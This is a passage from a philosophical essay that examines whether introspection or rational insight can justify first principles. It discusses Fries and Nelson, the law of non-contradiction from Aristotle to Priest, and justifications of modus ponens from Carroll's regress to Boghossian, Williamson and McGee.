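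The regressive method could lead to such a law because someone who complains that his noisy neighbour would never tolerate the same noise from others seems to assume that exchanging places does not change what is permissible. But the law does not determine which interests matter more, so Nelson added an account of people's "true" interest. He identified this with rational self-determination, which includes a love of truth, justice and beauty, and supported the account by analysing aesthetic feeling.

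Nelson considered two shipwrecked people clinging to a plank that can carry only one. He concluded that if one has a highly cultivated mind and the other has no higher interests, the second has a duty to let go.

Franke suspects that the aesthetic feeling Nelson analysed was his own. If so, analysing it could reveal what Nelson valued, and perhaps what some other people value, but not an interest that everyone has. Nelson compared his procedure to analytical chemistry. Franke answers that an empirical procedure of this kind needs a test of whether the analysis is correct, and Nelson had none. Nobody else could examine Nelson's feeling in the way that another laboratory can examine a chemist's sample.

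Franke's objection concerns the ideal of a cultivated life, but one can raise it about the moral law too. A man may find that his complaints about unfairness presuppose that people are equal. He has then learned what he must accept if he wants to keep making those complaints. Someone who believed in a natural aristocracy would make different complaints and might find a different principle behind them.

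### The charge of psychologism

Many nineteenth-century philosophers dismissed Fries as a defender of psychologism, the view that the principles of logic or ethics are grounded in facts about how minds work. Pulte quotes the objection from the historian of philosophy Kuno Fischer: "Whatever is a priori can never be recognized a posteriori." Fischer thought that inner experience cannot reveal a principle that does not rest on experience.

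Friesians reply that Fischer confuses exhibiting a principle with proving it. Nelson illustrates the difference with Euclid's parallel postulate, in effect the claim that through a point outside a straight line there is exactly one parallel to it. Call this A, and let B be the statement that A cannot be proved from the other axioms. Mathematicians have proved B, but B is a statement *about* A and does not provide grounds for it. Similarly, let C be the principle of causality, and let D be the statement that people have nonintuitive immediate knowledge that contains the ground of C. D is empirical and belongs to psychology, while C is *a priori* and belongs to metaphysics.

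This is a good answer to Fischer. A historian can discover empirically, from a clay tablet, that a Babylonian scribe knew a certain theorem, even though the theorem itself is not empirical. Kubalica (2017), in *Leonard Nelson and Metaphysical Knowledge against the Neo-Kantian Background*, accordingly calls Fries's psychologism "only ostensible". Herrmann points out that Fries himself criticised his contemporary Friedrich Eduard Beneke for trying to ground philosophical knowledge in inner experience.

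But the analogy with geometry fails where it matters most for justification. Mathematicians can prove B by describing a system in which the other axioms hold and A does not, so B leaves it open whether A is true. D, however, implies that C is true, because people cannot have immediate knowledge of something false. The historian can call the scribe's belief knowledge because she can check the theorem herself.

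A person can perhaps establish by introspection that she relies on C in all her judgments about change, but this is weaker than D. To establish D, she must also show that C is true, which she cannot do by introspection alone. The charge of psychologism is therefore unfair as a description of Fries's aim, but his critics were right that examining the mind does not by itself justify the principles found there.

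Ernst Cassirer, a later Kantian, asked Fries's followers how they knew that the principles they exhibited were true. Fries had already answered that people cannot step outside their experience to compare their knowledge with things in themselves. According to Herrmann, he relied on a "feeling of truth" and on what he called the self-trust of reason, without which no inquiry could begin. Every inquirer may need some trust of this kind. But then trust ends the regress of justification. The inquirer learns from introspection only which principles she trusts, and people with opposite principles can trust their reason equally.

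Karl Popper learned about Fries from Julius Kraft, a relative of his who had been Nelson's pupil. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper used the name "Fries's trilemma" for a choice that he thought anyone who tries to justify the statements of science must face:

- *dogmatism*, which accepts some statements without justification;
- *infinite regress*, which justifies every statement by further statements;
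- *psychologism*, which allows perceptual experience, and not only other statements, to justify a statement.

Popper thought that Fries had chosen the third, psychologism. Here the term concerns the justification of observation reports, whereas in Fischer's objection it concerns the source of *a priori* principles. As Floridi observes, Popper had changed the problem. Fries was concerned with the premises of a theory of knowledge, and Popper with the basic statements that scientists use to test their theories, such as that a needle points to 5.

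Popper's own solution was that scientists decide to accept basic statements and remain willing to test them further. The regress is then harmless, since scientists never have to complete it. Experience may cause a scientist to accept a basic statement, but in Popper's view it does not justify the statement.

The Friesian web page *Sir Karl Popper (1902-1994)* argues that Popper misread Fries as basing immediate knowledge on a subjective sense of certainty. The criticism is partly fair. Fries did not think that immediate knowledge is a feeling, but he did rely on a feeling to recognise it. Popper's alternative is little help with first principles, because nobody can test them by repeating an observation.

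### When two people exhibit different principles

Suppose Ruth examines her moral judgments and reports that they rest on the principle that suffering is bad, whoever suffers. Simon examines his and reports the principle that only undeserved suffering is bad. Nelson would say that at least one of them has misdescribed knowledge they both have, but it is difficult to find out which.

They might look at more of their judgments. If Simon is outraged when a prison doctor leaves a guilty man in agony, Ruth can tell him that his principle does not fit his reaction. Arguments like this sometimes succeed. But Kleinknecht notes, crediting Jörg Schroth, that Nelson used "presupposition" in two opposite senses. A judgment may presuppose its consequences, or it may presuppose premises that imply it. Nelson mostly needed the second sense, in which a judgment can have many presuppositions. For example,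 the judgment that a farmer should treat a lame horse follows from the principle that people should relieve suffering, given a few facts about horses. Given other facts, it also follows from the principle that people should take care of their property.

Kleinknecht also doubts that anyone can show that a principle was in a person's mind before she formulated it. She may have generalised from her particular judgments, and the more general her formulation, the less certain she can be that it is right. For example, the rule that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* holds for ordinary numbers but fails for the infinite ordinal numbers of set theory, where 1 + ω ≠ ω + 1. Someone who adds up a bill backwards has never had to choose between the unrestricted rule and one limited to ordinary numbers, and there may be no fact about which her mind contained. The same may be true of Ruth and Simon if neither had considered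 deserved suffering before.

They could also talk it through with others. Nelson revived the Socratic conversation as a way of teaching philosophy. His pupil Gustav Heckmann developed a form of it in which a group usually starts from an experience one member describes and works towards a principle that all can accept. But Nelson had argued in Bologna that agreement cannot be the criterion of truth, so by his reasoning a consensus in favour of Ruth would not show that she was right.

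The Friesians disagreed seriously among themselves about geometry. Fries had tried to prove the parallel postulate, while Nelson maintained that intuition makes Euclid's axioms certain. Kleinknecht replies by imagining a line that crosses another and turns slowly about a fixed point. The crossing moves further away until the lines are parallel, when it vanishes. We cannot intuit where it went, which suggests that intuition is no guide to what happens at infinity.

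Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity then described physical space with a non-Euclidean geometry. Pulte reports that the logician Kurt Grelling, who had written with Nelson on the paradoxes of set theory, left the group in 1922 after quarrelling with him about relativity. Physicists could compare Einstein's predictions with measurements, such as those of starlight passing close to the sun. Ruth and Simon have no measurements to compare their principles with, and if each is consistent and still trusts the principle they found, the Friesian method gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

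## The law of non-contradiction and the inability to doubt it

Ruth and Simon found different moral principles by examining their own minds, but hardly anyone reports finding the opposite of the law of non-contradiction there. Aristotle, who called this law the most certain of all principles, held that nothing can both have and lack an attribute at the same time and in the same respect. A shutter can be green this year and white the next, or green outside and white inside, but no part of it can be both green and not green at once.

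The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* distinguishes three versions of the law in his text:

- *Things*: nothing both has and lacks the same attribute.
- *Truth*: a statement and its negation are never both true.
- *Belief*: nobody can believe both that something is so and that it is not so.

Introspection could directly confirm only the version about belief, because only that version concerns minds. Aristotle derived it from the version about things, arguing that contradictory opinions are contrary attributes, so nobody can have both at once. This conclusion is doubtful, because many people do have contradictory beliefs, as the University of Vermont's *Aristotle's Principle of Non-Contradiction* observes. Aristotle may have meant that nobody can *rationally* have them. Either way, he argued from the law to a claim about minds, whereas a defence of the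 law by introspection has to argue from a claim about minds to the law.

### Why nobody can prove the law

Aristotle thought that people who ask for a proof of the law of non-contradiction lack education, because proofs have to start somewhere. He challenged them to name a more self-evident principle. He also noticed that people who prove anything else ultimately rely on this law.

A textbook proof of the law of non-contradiction is circular. It supposes that *p* and not-*p* are both true, notes that this is a contradiction, and concludes that the supposition is false. The last step assumes that a contradiction cannot be true, which is the point at issue. Different premises would not help, because a person who doubts the law can accept any derivation of it and answer that the law is true and also false. One can exclude that answer only by assuming the law.

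### Spencer's test

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that introspection could justify beliefs that proof cannot. In an essay of 1853, and later in *The Principles of Psychology*, he defended what he called the universal postulate, that a belief has the highest possible warrant when its negation is inconceivable.

He complained that people use "inconceivable" for anything they find incredible. It is unbelievable that a cannonball fired from England should reach America, but one can picture it landing there. It is inconceivable that one side of a triangle should be as long as the other two together, because the triangle disappears as soon as one tries to picture it. To apply the test, a person has to

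1. break the belief down into propositions too simple to divide further,
2. bring to mind what the words of each one stand for, and not only the words,
3. try as hard as possible to think the opposite, and
4. accept the proposition if every attempt fails.

Someone who tries this with the law of non-contradiction might think of an apple as red and then try to think of it as also not red. Spencer reports that one thought drives the other out. He uses the example to discuss the law of excluded middle, which holds that a thing must either be so or not be so, but he thinks people know the law of non-contradiction by the same kind of failure. When Sir William Hamilton objected that inconceivability is no sign of impossibility, Spencer asked how Hamilton knew that a thing cannot both be and not be. Spencer saw no possible answer except that it is inconceivable.

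Spencer gave two reasons for trusting the test. The first was that a person's powers of conception are a record of her experience and that of her ancestors, so if she cannot separate two ideas, it is because nobody has ever met the one thing without the other. The second was that no better test is available. Even a critic of the test has to give reasons, and Spencer thought the critic could justify each step of her argument only by saying that she cannot conceive the opposite.

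### Mill on habit

Spencer was partly answering John Stuart Mill, who held in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* that what people can conceive depends largely on the history and habits of their own minds. Someone who has always met two things together may become unable to think of them apart, and may mistake this inability for an impossibility in nature. Mill took his examples from the history of science.

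- Highly educated people once rejected the idea that anyone lived on the opposite side of the earth, because they could not conceive of gravity acting upwards.
- The followers of Descartes resisted Newton's theory of gravitation because it seemed inconceivable that a body could act where it was not.
- William Whewell, a philosopher of science and a contemporary of Mill's, wrote that we cannot conceive of chemical elements combining except in definite proportions. Chemists had learned this by experiment, and so recently that the discoverer was still alive.

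Whewell later explained that he had meant only that chemists might come to see this in the future. But he had also observed that people come to regard defeated scientific theories as inconceivable, and Mill gladly quoted that observation.

Spencer replied that Mill's examples are complex propositions, to which the test does not apply. A person can see directly which of two straight lines lying side by side is longer, but has to work out in steps whether a straight line is longer than a bent one. Similarly, she can see directly that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, but needs a proof of Pythagoras's theorem.

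Spencer added that people often apply the test badly. In his example, a boy adding up a column keeps getting the wrong total, and when his master has him do it aloud, he says that 35 and 9 are 46. The boy has not really thought of the numbers. Spencer accused Mill of assuming that everyone has adequate powers of introspection, when many people misread all but the simplest states of their own minds. He pointed out that people also make mistakes in logic, and nobody gives up logic for that reason.

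This reply answers the example of people on the far side of the earth, whom anyone can picture. Mill himself later said that they had been unbelievable, not unimaginable. The other examples are harder to dismiss. Before seeing a proof, people have no immediate sense that Pythagoras's theorem must be true or must be false. But Descartes's followers, on Mill's account, found action at a distance inconceivable without going through any steps, and the proposition seemed simple to them. Mill also warned that a very rapid inference can feel like direct awareness, as when people judge how far away something is. If so, a person cannot always tell by introspection whether a proposition is simple enough for Spencer's test.

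One of Spencer's examples illustrates the danger. He claimed that people have always accepted, as a direct verdict of consciousness, that adding equals to unequals gives unequal sums. Like the rule that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, this fails for infinite numbers, since adding the same infinite number to 1 and to 2 gives equal sums. Spencer could reply that the Greeks had only finite quantities in mind, but trying harder to conceive the opposite would not have shown them that they needed that restriction.

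Spencer also denied that scientists had ever learned to conceive of gravity acting across empty space. He thought they had merely stopped trying, and that any astronomer who claimed to conceive it had misunderstood what conceiving is. Spencer may be right, but then one person can overrule another's report of what they can conceive, and neither can settle the disagreement by introspecting again.

Mill asked why anyone should rely on the record of experience when the experience itself is available. Until Humphry Davy discovered potassium, all experience suggested that metals sink in water. Someone who cites that experience can ask how wide it was and how much it proves, but saying only that she cannot conceive of a floating metal obscures these questions. It does not help if the tendency to believe that metals sink is inherited, since something other than the belief's truth may have led her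 ancestors to accept it.

Mill had no example of people giving up the law of non-contradiction, however, and did not doubt it himself. He regarded it as one of our first generalisations from experience, drawn from observing that light excludes darkness and sound excludes silence. But he thought its original basis was that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other, which we know "by the simplest observation of our own minds". Mill therefore relied on introspection for this law nearly as much as Spencer did.

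In "Criteria of Truth and Error" (*Mind*, 1900), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick judged Spencer's test useful but not infallible. That seems right. Trying to conceive the opposite of a belief is a good way to expose a prejudice, and a belief that survives has passed a check that many fail. Sidgwick also thought a person should lose confidence in an intuition when someone else has a conflicting one, unless she can show independently that the other person is a worse judge.

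### Laws of thought and laws of truth

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, argued that even if no human being could conceive of a true contradiction, this would not be a reason to think the law of non-contradiction true. In the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he distinguished the laws of truth from the laws by which people take things to be true. A psychologist can discover how people judge without establishing whether they judge correctly.

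Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. Someone who thinks that logic describes how minds work can say only that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. Frege would say that the beings suffer from an unknown kind of madness, and he thought it made sense to ask which side is right. He also considered the view that we must accept the laws of logic because our thinking would otherwise collapse into confusion. He neither accepted nor rejected this view, but remarked that it would explain why we take the laws to be true, not why they are true.

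Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, criticised Mill and Spencer in his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He doubted that belief and disbelief always exclude each other, since a person who is delirious or merely muddled may have both. If Mill restricted the claim to people in a normal state, he would have to explain which states are normal without using logic as the standard. Even then, the claim would be a rough generalisation from observation and would make the law of non-contradiction at best highly probable, whereas logicians treat the law as exact and without exceptions. Above all, they take it to be about statements, not acts of believing. Husserl compared the mind to a calculating machine. Mechanics explains why the machine displays a certain figure, but one needs arithmetic to explain why that figure is correct.

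Spencer had an answer of sorts. He believed that constant relations among things produce constant relations among thoughts, so that what people must think generally matches what must be so. But this is a theory about nature, and nobody could support it with evidence without already using logic. He admitted as much when he wrote that people can trust reasoning only on the *assumption* that the two correspond. His test could therefore establish that people are unable to doubt the law and perhaps, if they have no other way to reason, that they cannot do without it. It could not establish that the law is true. (The followers of Fries faced a similar gap between possessing a principle and knowing it.)

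### Aristotle's challenge to the denier

Aristotle's own defence depends on conversation instead of introspection. He asks his opponent only to say something that has a meaning both for himself and for somebody else. He does not ask him to grant that something either is or is not so, because the opponent could object that this begs the question. If the opponent refuses to say anything meaningful, there is nobody to argue with, and Aristotle compares him to a vegetable. If he agrees, the argument goes roughly as follows.

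1. The opponent uses a word with a definite meaning. Let the word be "man", and let it mean "two-footed animal".
2. If it is true to call something a man, then it must be a two-footed animal.
3. "Must" means that it is impossible for the thing not to be one.
4. So the thing cannot be a man and also, in the same sense, not be a man.

Aristotle thinks this avoids begging the question because the opponent supplies the starting point. In Aristotle's words, the opponent "listens to reason" while "disowning reason". Aristotle later adds an argument from behaviour. Someone who really thought that falling into a well was both good and not good would have no reason to walk round it, yet the opponent does walk round it.

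The step from (3) to (4) is open to challenge. A determined opponent could agree that it is impossible for a man not to be a two-footed animal, and still say that some men are not two-footed animals. Aristotle would call this absurd, but only because it is a contradiction. The opponent has agreed to use a word with a definite meaning, and Aristotle needs a further argument to show that such a word can never both apply and fail to apply.

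Massie (2022), in *Contradiction, Being, and Meaning in Aristotle's Metaphysics Gamma*, concludes that Aristotle "cannot prove what is beyond proof". Kupreeva thinks he has a more modest aim, which is to show that, given that the law is true, people must believe it and cannot plausibly reject it. On that reading, Aristotle's refutation is meant to establish that anyone who speaks and thinks needs the law. This is a stronger claim than that people cannot doubt it, since a person might be unable to doubt something she could easily do without.

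### Priest and the liar

Aristotle's argument is most convincing against someone who accepts every contradiction. If everything is both a man and not a man, then calling something a man conveys nothing. The contemporary philosopher Graham Priest accepts only some contradictions, mainly because of the liar paradox.

Suppose a blackboard has one sentence on it: "The sentence on this blackboard is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. Either way, it seems to be both true and not true.

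Mill's remarks on excluded middle suggest a way out. He thought that some strings of words, such as "Abracadabra is a second intention", are neither true nor false because they have no meaning. Perhaps the sentence on the blackboard is also meaningless. But then it is not true, and that is what the words on the blackboard appear to mean. Logicians have developed more elaborate solutions, such as forbidding a language to contain its own word for "true". Priest argues that these solutions all either rule out things people can plainly say or let the paradox back in, and that it is simpler to accept the contradiction.

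Most logicians object that if one contradiction were true, all the others would follow by a short argument. Suppose that *p* and not-*p* are both true, and let *q* be any statement.

1. Since *p* is true, "*p* or *q*" is true.
2. But not-*p* is true as well.
3. So *q* is true.

Priest rejects the last step. If *p* is both true and false, then "*p* or *q*" can be true because of *p* alone, and the truth of not-*p* does not support *q*. So he can hold that the sentence on the blackboard is both true and not true without holding that his shutters are both green and not green. He also uses words with definite meanings and avoids walking into wells. In *Doubt Truth to Be a Liar* (2006), he argues that Aristotle's arguments show at most that not *every* contradiction is true.

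Defenders of Aristotle can ask Priest how he rules anything out. If he says "The shutter is not green", an ordinary listener takes him to rule out its being green. But in his view a statement and its negation can both be true, so his words alone do not rule this out. Priest answers by distinguishing rejecting a statement from accepting its negation. He agrees that nobody can accept and reject the same statement at the same time. He accepts both the sentence on the blackboard and its negation, so he rejects neither.

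This is very close to what Mill claimed to observe in his own mind, that belief and disbelief exclude each other. Priest can make the same observation and still accept contradictions, because he does not think that believing not-*p* is the same as disbelieving *p*. So even if Mill observed his mind correctly, introspection does not favour either side. Something like Aristotle's conclusion still holds, because the ability to rule some things out seems indispensable to people who talk to one another. But this is a weaker principle than the law that no contradiction is ever true.

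Spencer might say that Priest has not translated his words into thoughts, and only believes that he believes in a true contradiction. But it is hard to know what the translation would be. One can try to picture an apple that is red and not red, and fail, but the sentence on the blackboard is not about how anything looks.

### Lewis's refusal

The metaphysician David Lewis declined to argue with Priest. In a 1982 paper, "Logic for Equivocators", he affirmed that no truth has a true negation, but conceded that he could not defend this against critics who had called so much into question. He took this as a reason to reject the rule that philosophers must always be ready to defend their views in debate. Later, when invited to contribute to a book on the law, he replied that a debate needs common ground, which could not include the disputed law. The principles that both sides accepted, he said,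 were so much less certain than the law that it hardly mattered whether they could be used to defend it.

Lewis claimed that the law of non-contradiction is true, not merely that he could not doubt or dispense with it, but he offered no argument for it. This is reasonable if, as Alston held, a person can be justified in a belief without being able to show that it is justified. A proof from less certain premises would add little. But by Sidgwick's rule, Lewis should have lost some confidence unless he could show independently that Priest was a worse judge, and his clearest evidence for that was Priest's rejection of the law. Lewis could reply that he was more certain of the law than of any rule about disagreement. Someone equally certain that some contradiction is true could make the same reply, though Priest himself prefers to defend his view with arguments.

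## Achilles, the Tortoise and the justification of modus ponens

The law of non-contradiction is a statement, which a person can accept or reject. Logic also includes rules for inferring some statements from others, and Priest and his critics disagree about those as well. The best known rule is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer Q from P and "If P, then Q". For example, from "Today is Tuesday" and "If today is Tuesday, the library is closed", we can infer that the library is closed. People reason like this many times a day, but few could give a reason for doing so. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, the logician and author of *Alice in Wonderland*, published a short comic dialogue about what happens when someone tries to justify the rule.

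### Carroll's regress

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back with a notebook. The Tortoise has him write down part of Euclid's first proof, which amounts to this:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

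One reader might refuse to accept Z because he doubts A or B. Another might accept A and B but not accept that Z follows from them. The Tortoise plays the second reader and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided he writes C down. But it still does not accept Z, because a reader might accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore adds (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D and asks for (E). When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

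At every stage, the Tortoise accepts a list of statements that entails Z but does not infer Z from it. Adding C did not improve the argument, since Z already followed from A and B. The Tortoise still has to make an inference, and adding statements to the notebook cannot replace it. *Created Already In Motion* quotes a remark by Douglas Hofstadter that the Tortoise "flattens" whatever Achilles considers a rule into one more string of symbols. Similarly, logicians give a formal system rules as well as axioms because nobody could derive anything from axioms alone.

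In *Logic and the limits of explanation*, Chapman (2006) considers and rejects the argument, which the story may suggest, that no argument is logically valid. This seems right, because whether A and B could be true while Z is false does not depend on what the Tortoise is willing to accept. The story is more of a problem for theories about what a *person* needs in order to be justified in drawing a conclusion.

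### Whether a reasoner must see that the conclusion follows

Fumerton's principle about inference requires a person to be justified in believing that her evidence supports her conclusion. Critics think this puts her in Achilles's position. Paul Boghossian develops the criticism in *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a symposium with Williamson. In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing. Suppose this conclusion is justified only if he can know, by reflection alone, that his premises are a good reason for it. How could he know that?

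He cannot argue for it without using the kind of reasoning in question. So suppose he has a rational insight that modus ponens is valid in general. To apply the insight to Argerich, he has to reason as follows.

1. If an inference has the form of modus ponens, it is valid.
2. My inference about Argerich has that form.
3. So my inference about Argerich is valid.

But this is another case of modus ponens. He can justifiably conclude that his inference is valid only if he can already use modus ponens justifiably, which is what the insight was supposed to explain. An insight into the particular inference would not help either. He would still have to get from "This inference is valid, and I am justified in believing its premises" to "I am justified in believing its conclusion", and Boghossian thinks he could do so only by a further inference.

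Fumerton responds that a thinker can be directly acquainted with the fact that one proposition entails another, so she does not need to infer that A and B support Z or add this as a third premise. Her awareness of the connection is part of what justifies her in moving from A and B to Z. Crispin Wright, whom Boghossian quotes, thinks an internalist has to say something of this kind. In Wright's comparison, seeing that a conclusion follows would justify accepting it as directly as seeing the colour of the sky justifies believing that it is blue.

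Boghossian finds the comparison implausible. Dark clouds justify a belief that it will rain only with the help of an inference, because what one sees is too far from what one concludes. He thinks "If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true" and "I am justified in believing the conclusion" are similarly far apart. Fumerton could answer that someone who concludes that Argerich is playing need not form any belief about whether she herself is justified. He could add that dark clouds sometimes pass without rain, whereas A and B cannot be true without Z. These replies seem enough to keep him out of Carroll's regress. But acquaintance with an entailment would be a form of rational insight, and Boghossian complains that nobody has explained what such insight consists in.

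### Arguing for a rule by using it

Perhaps one could argue for modus ponens in the ordinary way, by showing that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Here is a short argument.

1. Suppose that "P" and "If P, then Q" are both true.
2. Then P.
3. And if P, then Q.
4. So Q. (*This step uses modus ponens.*)
5. So "Q" is true.

A logician could avoid using modus ponens in step 4 by taking "If P, then Q" to mean "Either not P, or Q". But to get Q from that, she has to use the truth of P to rule out "not P". That step relies on another undefended rule, the one that Priest rejects.

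The argument is not circular in the most familiar way, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. It is *rule-circular*, meaning that it argues for a rule by using that rule. According to Chapman, any justification of a basic rule of deduction will be rule-circular, which exposes it to the charges that it "begs the question" and "keeps bad company". (Defences of whole faculties, such as perception, face a related difficulty.)

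A person who doubts modus ponens will not be persuaded, since she will stop at step 4. Boghossian thinks the argument still has some value, because somebody who is already entitled to use the rule may come to know by rule-circular reasoning that it is valid, though the argument could not be what entitles her to use it.

The charge about bad company is more serious. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", and gave it two rules:

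- from P, infer "P tonk Q";
- from "P tonk Q", infer Q.

Someone who accepts the rules for "tonk" can prove anything. The first rule lets them infer "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white", and the second lets them infer "the moon is made of cheese" from that. Yet a believer in tonk can defend the second rule in the same way the logician defended modus ponens.

1. Suppose that "P tonk Q" is true.
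2. Then P tonk Q.
3. So Q. (*This step uses the second rule for tonk.*)
4. So "Q" is true.

The first rule has a similar defence, but so does every other rule. One supposes that the rule's premises are true, applies the rule, and adds that the result is true. This works for the common fallacy of inferring P from Q and "If P, then Q", and even for a rule that allows people to infer the opposite of whatever they believe. Since any rule can be defended this way, the defence is no evidence for any of them. We reject tonk because it lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese from a claim about snow, and in rejecting it we rely on other rules and beliefs that we already trust.

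### Blind but blameless inference

Boghossian rejects the suggestion that, if no argument gives people the right to use modus ponens, they have that right simply because the rule is valid. He thinks this would justify too many inferences. Suppose someone is told that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this inference never leads from truth to falsehood. But someone who has never heard of the proof isn't justified in making the inference, just as Norman the clairvoyant isn't justified in believing that the President is in New York.

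So validity is not enough, but the demand that people be able to see the validity of every inference they make is too strong if Carroll's regress defeats it. Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind" but blameless, meaning that a person is justified in making them although she can give no reflective account of why. He finds it hard to believe that these inferences form a bare list, starting with modus ponens, with nothing to explain what is on it. Gilbert Harman suggests that people may keep whatever methods they start with until some conflict arises in their views. Boghossian replies that a person already needs some logic to tell which views conflict.

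His own answer is that making certain inferences is part of having certain concepts. A child who believed that if it rained the picnic was off, and that it was raining, but saw no reason to think the picnic was off, would not seem to have grasped "if". If one must be willing to reason by modus ponens to have the concept, nobody could have checked the rule before using it, because without the rule they could not have had a thought containing "if" to check.

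As it stands, this would let in too much, as Boghossian recognises. His examples include the following.

- To have the concept *tonk*, one would have to be willing to follow Prior's two rules.
- To have the concept expressed by the old slur "boche", as Michael Dummett described it, one must be willing to infer that a man is boche from his being German, and that he is cruel from his being boche.
- Boghossian's invented word "flurg" applies to any elliptical equation, and one may infer of anything flurg that it corresponds to a "modular form". Wiles had to prove a connection of this kind on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody can become entitled to a deep result by making up a word.

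Boghossian says that nobody could have the concept *tonk*, because a person who was ready to infer anything from anything would no longer be recognisable as having beliefs. He does not say this about the other two. He objects to *flurg* because it commits its users to a theory when they could have left the question open. The physicists' term "neutrino" avoids this problem, because to understand it one has to accept only that *if* anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. A person who doubts that there are any neutrinos can accept this too. Boghossian holds that thinkers should use a cautious, conditional version of a concept whenever there is one. "If" has no such version, since one would need "if" to formulate it. A person therefore has to either accept the concept, and modus ponens with it, or do without it.

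This is ingenious, but having no alternative seems to excuse the use of a rule more than it justifies it. If someone can think only by a certain rule, we can't blame her for using it, but the rule may still be a bad one. Boghossian says he is concerned only with blamelessness, and he leaves open whether an inference must also be valid to justify its conclusion.

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that no account based on meaning can fundamentally explain why people are justified in using modus ponens. They agree that thinkers do not need a non-circular defence of every rule they use, but hold that a theorist must still explain why modus ponens is acceptable and "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation" is not. They suggest that a basic method is justified if it is indispensable to a project we are rationally required to pursue. Boghossian (2012), in *What is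 inference?*, came to think that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine his own concept-based account.

### Competent speakers who reject elementary logic

Williamson denies that understanding a word ever requires accepting a particular truth or making a particular inference. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a University of Notre Dame seminar handout on his argument, describes two of his characters who reject "Every vixen is a vixen", which looks as safe to accept as any sentence could be.

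Peter holds that "Every F is a G" implies that there are some Fs. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist. So he thinks that there are no vixens and that the sentence is false. Stephen has a theory of vague words on which the sentence is neither true nor false, because some animals are borderline cases of vixens.

Peter and Stephen both learned English in the usual way, mean to use "every" as everyone else does, and may have published articles defending their views about it. Williamson finds them "a bit odd in some of their views" but otherwise competent. This counts against the objection that they don't understand the word, since having a wrong theory of a word's meaning does not change what it means when one uses it. Understanding the sentence need not even involve a *disposition* to accept it, since nothing might ever induce Peter or Stephen to change his mind.

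A defender of Boghossian might say that understanding still *justifies* people in accepting the sentence, even if it does not make them accept it. Williamson replies that this depends on what "understanding" means. If it is what Peter and Stephen share with everyone else, it is not enough for knowledge, because they have it and do not know that every vixen is a vixen. If it also includes a person's logical abilities, it can explain why she knows a logical truth, but it can also explain why she knows any other truth that takes some ability to assess.

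Williamson also has a real example. The logician Vann McGee understands "if" as well as anyone, and McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, argues that the rule sometimes fails. Just before the American presidential election of 1980, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both of these premises:

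- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- The winner will be a Republican.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because if Reagan somehow lost, Carter would be President.

Suppose Reagan's chance of winning is 70 per cent, Carter's 28 and Anderson's 2. The first premise is certain, since there were only two Republicans in the race, and the second has a chance of 72 per cent. But if Reagan does not win, Anderson's chance is only 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent. One can be 72 per cent confident of both premises together, so the problem is not that small doubts about each have added up.

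In another of McGee's examples, he sees what looks like a large fish in a distant net. If the creature is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. He believes that it is a fish. But he does not believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because an animal in that net with lungs would more probably be a porpoise. Each of his examples has a premise with one "if" nested inside another. For simple conditionals like the one about the library, McGee thinks there is every reason to regard modus ponens as unexceptionable.

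Logicians can save the rule by reading "If P, then Q" as "Either not P, or Q". The conclusion then means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which has a 72 per cent chance, so the argument is harmless. McGee replies that people don't use "if" like this. Nobody who had seen the polls would have taken Reagan's expected win as enough reason to agree that if he lost, Anderson would win. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024), in *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, defend the rule differently. They argue that two features of how people interpret the example interfere with their sense of whether the inference is acceptable, but are irrelevant to its validity.

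Williamson's point holds whether or not McGee is right. If he is right, modus ponens is not valid for every English "if", and if he is wrong, a distinguished logician who speaks perfect English rejects some of its instances. Boghossian could weaken his claim and say that having the concept requires only a willingness to use the rule for simple conditionals, which McGee has. But some logicians go further than McGee. According to *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025), advocates of the Logic of Paradox, a system Priest developed, reject modus ponens. It would be strange to say that they do not know what "if" means.

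McGee also argues that even if someone can see by intuition that each valid inference she considers is correct, it does not follow that she can see, all at once, that *every* inference of the same form is correct. He thinks people had looked at many simple conditionals and generalised too fast, as a zoologist might after looking at too few animals.

### Trust without evidence

Boghossian took the word "blind" from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that he obeys a rule blindly, without choosing. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that giving grounds comes to an end in "our acting, which lies at the bottom of the language game", and not in propositions that strike people as true, which would be "a kind of seeing". He compares what people do not question to the hinges of a door, which must stay put for the door to turn.

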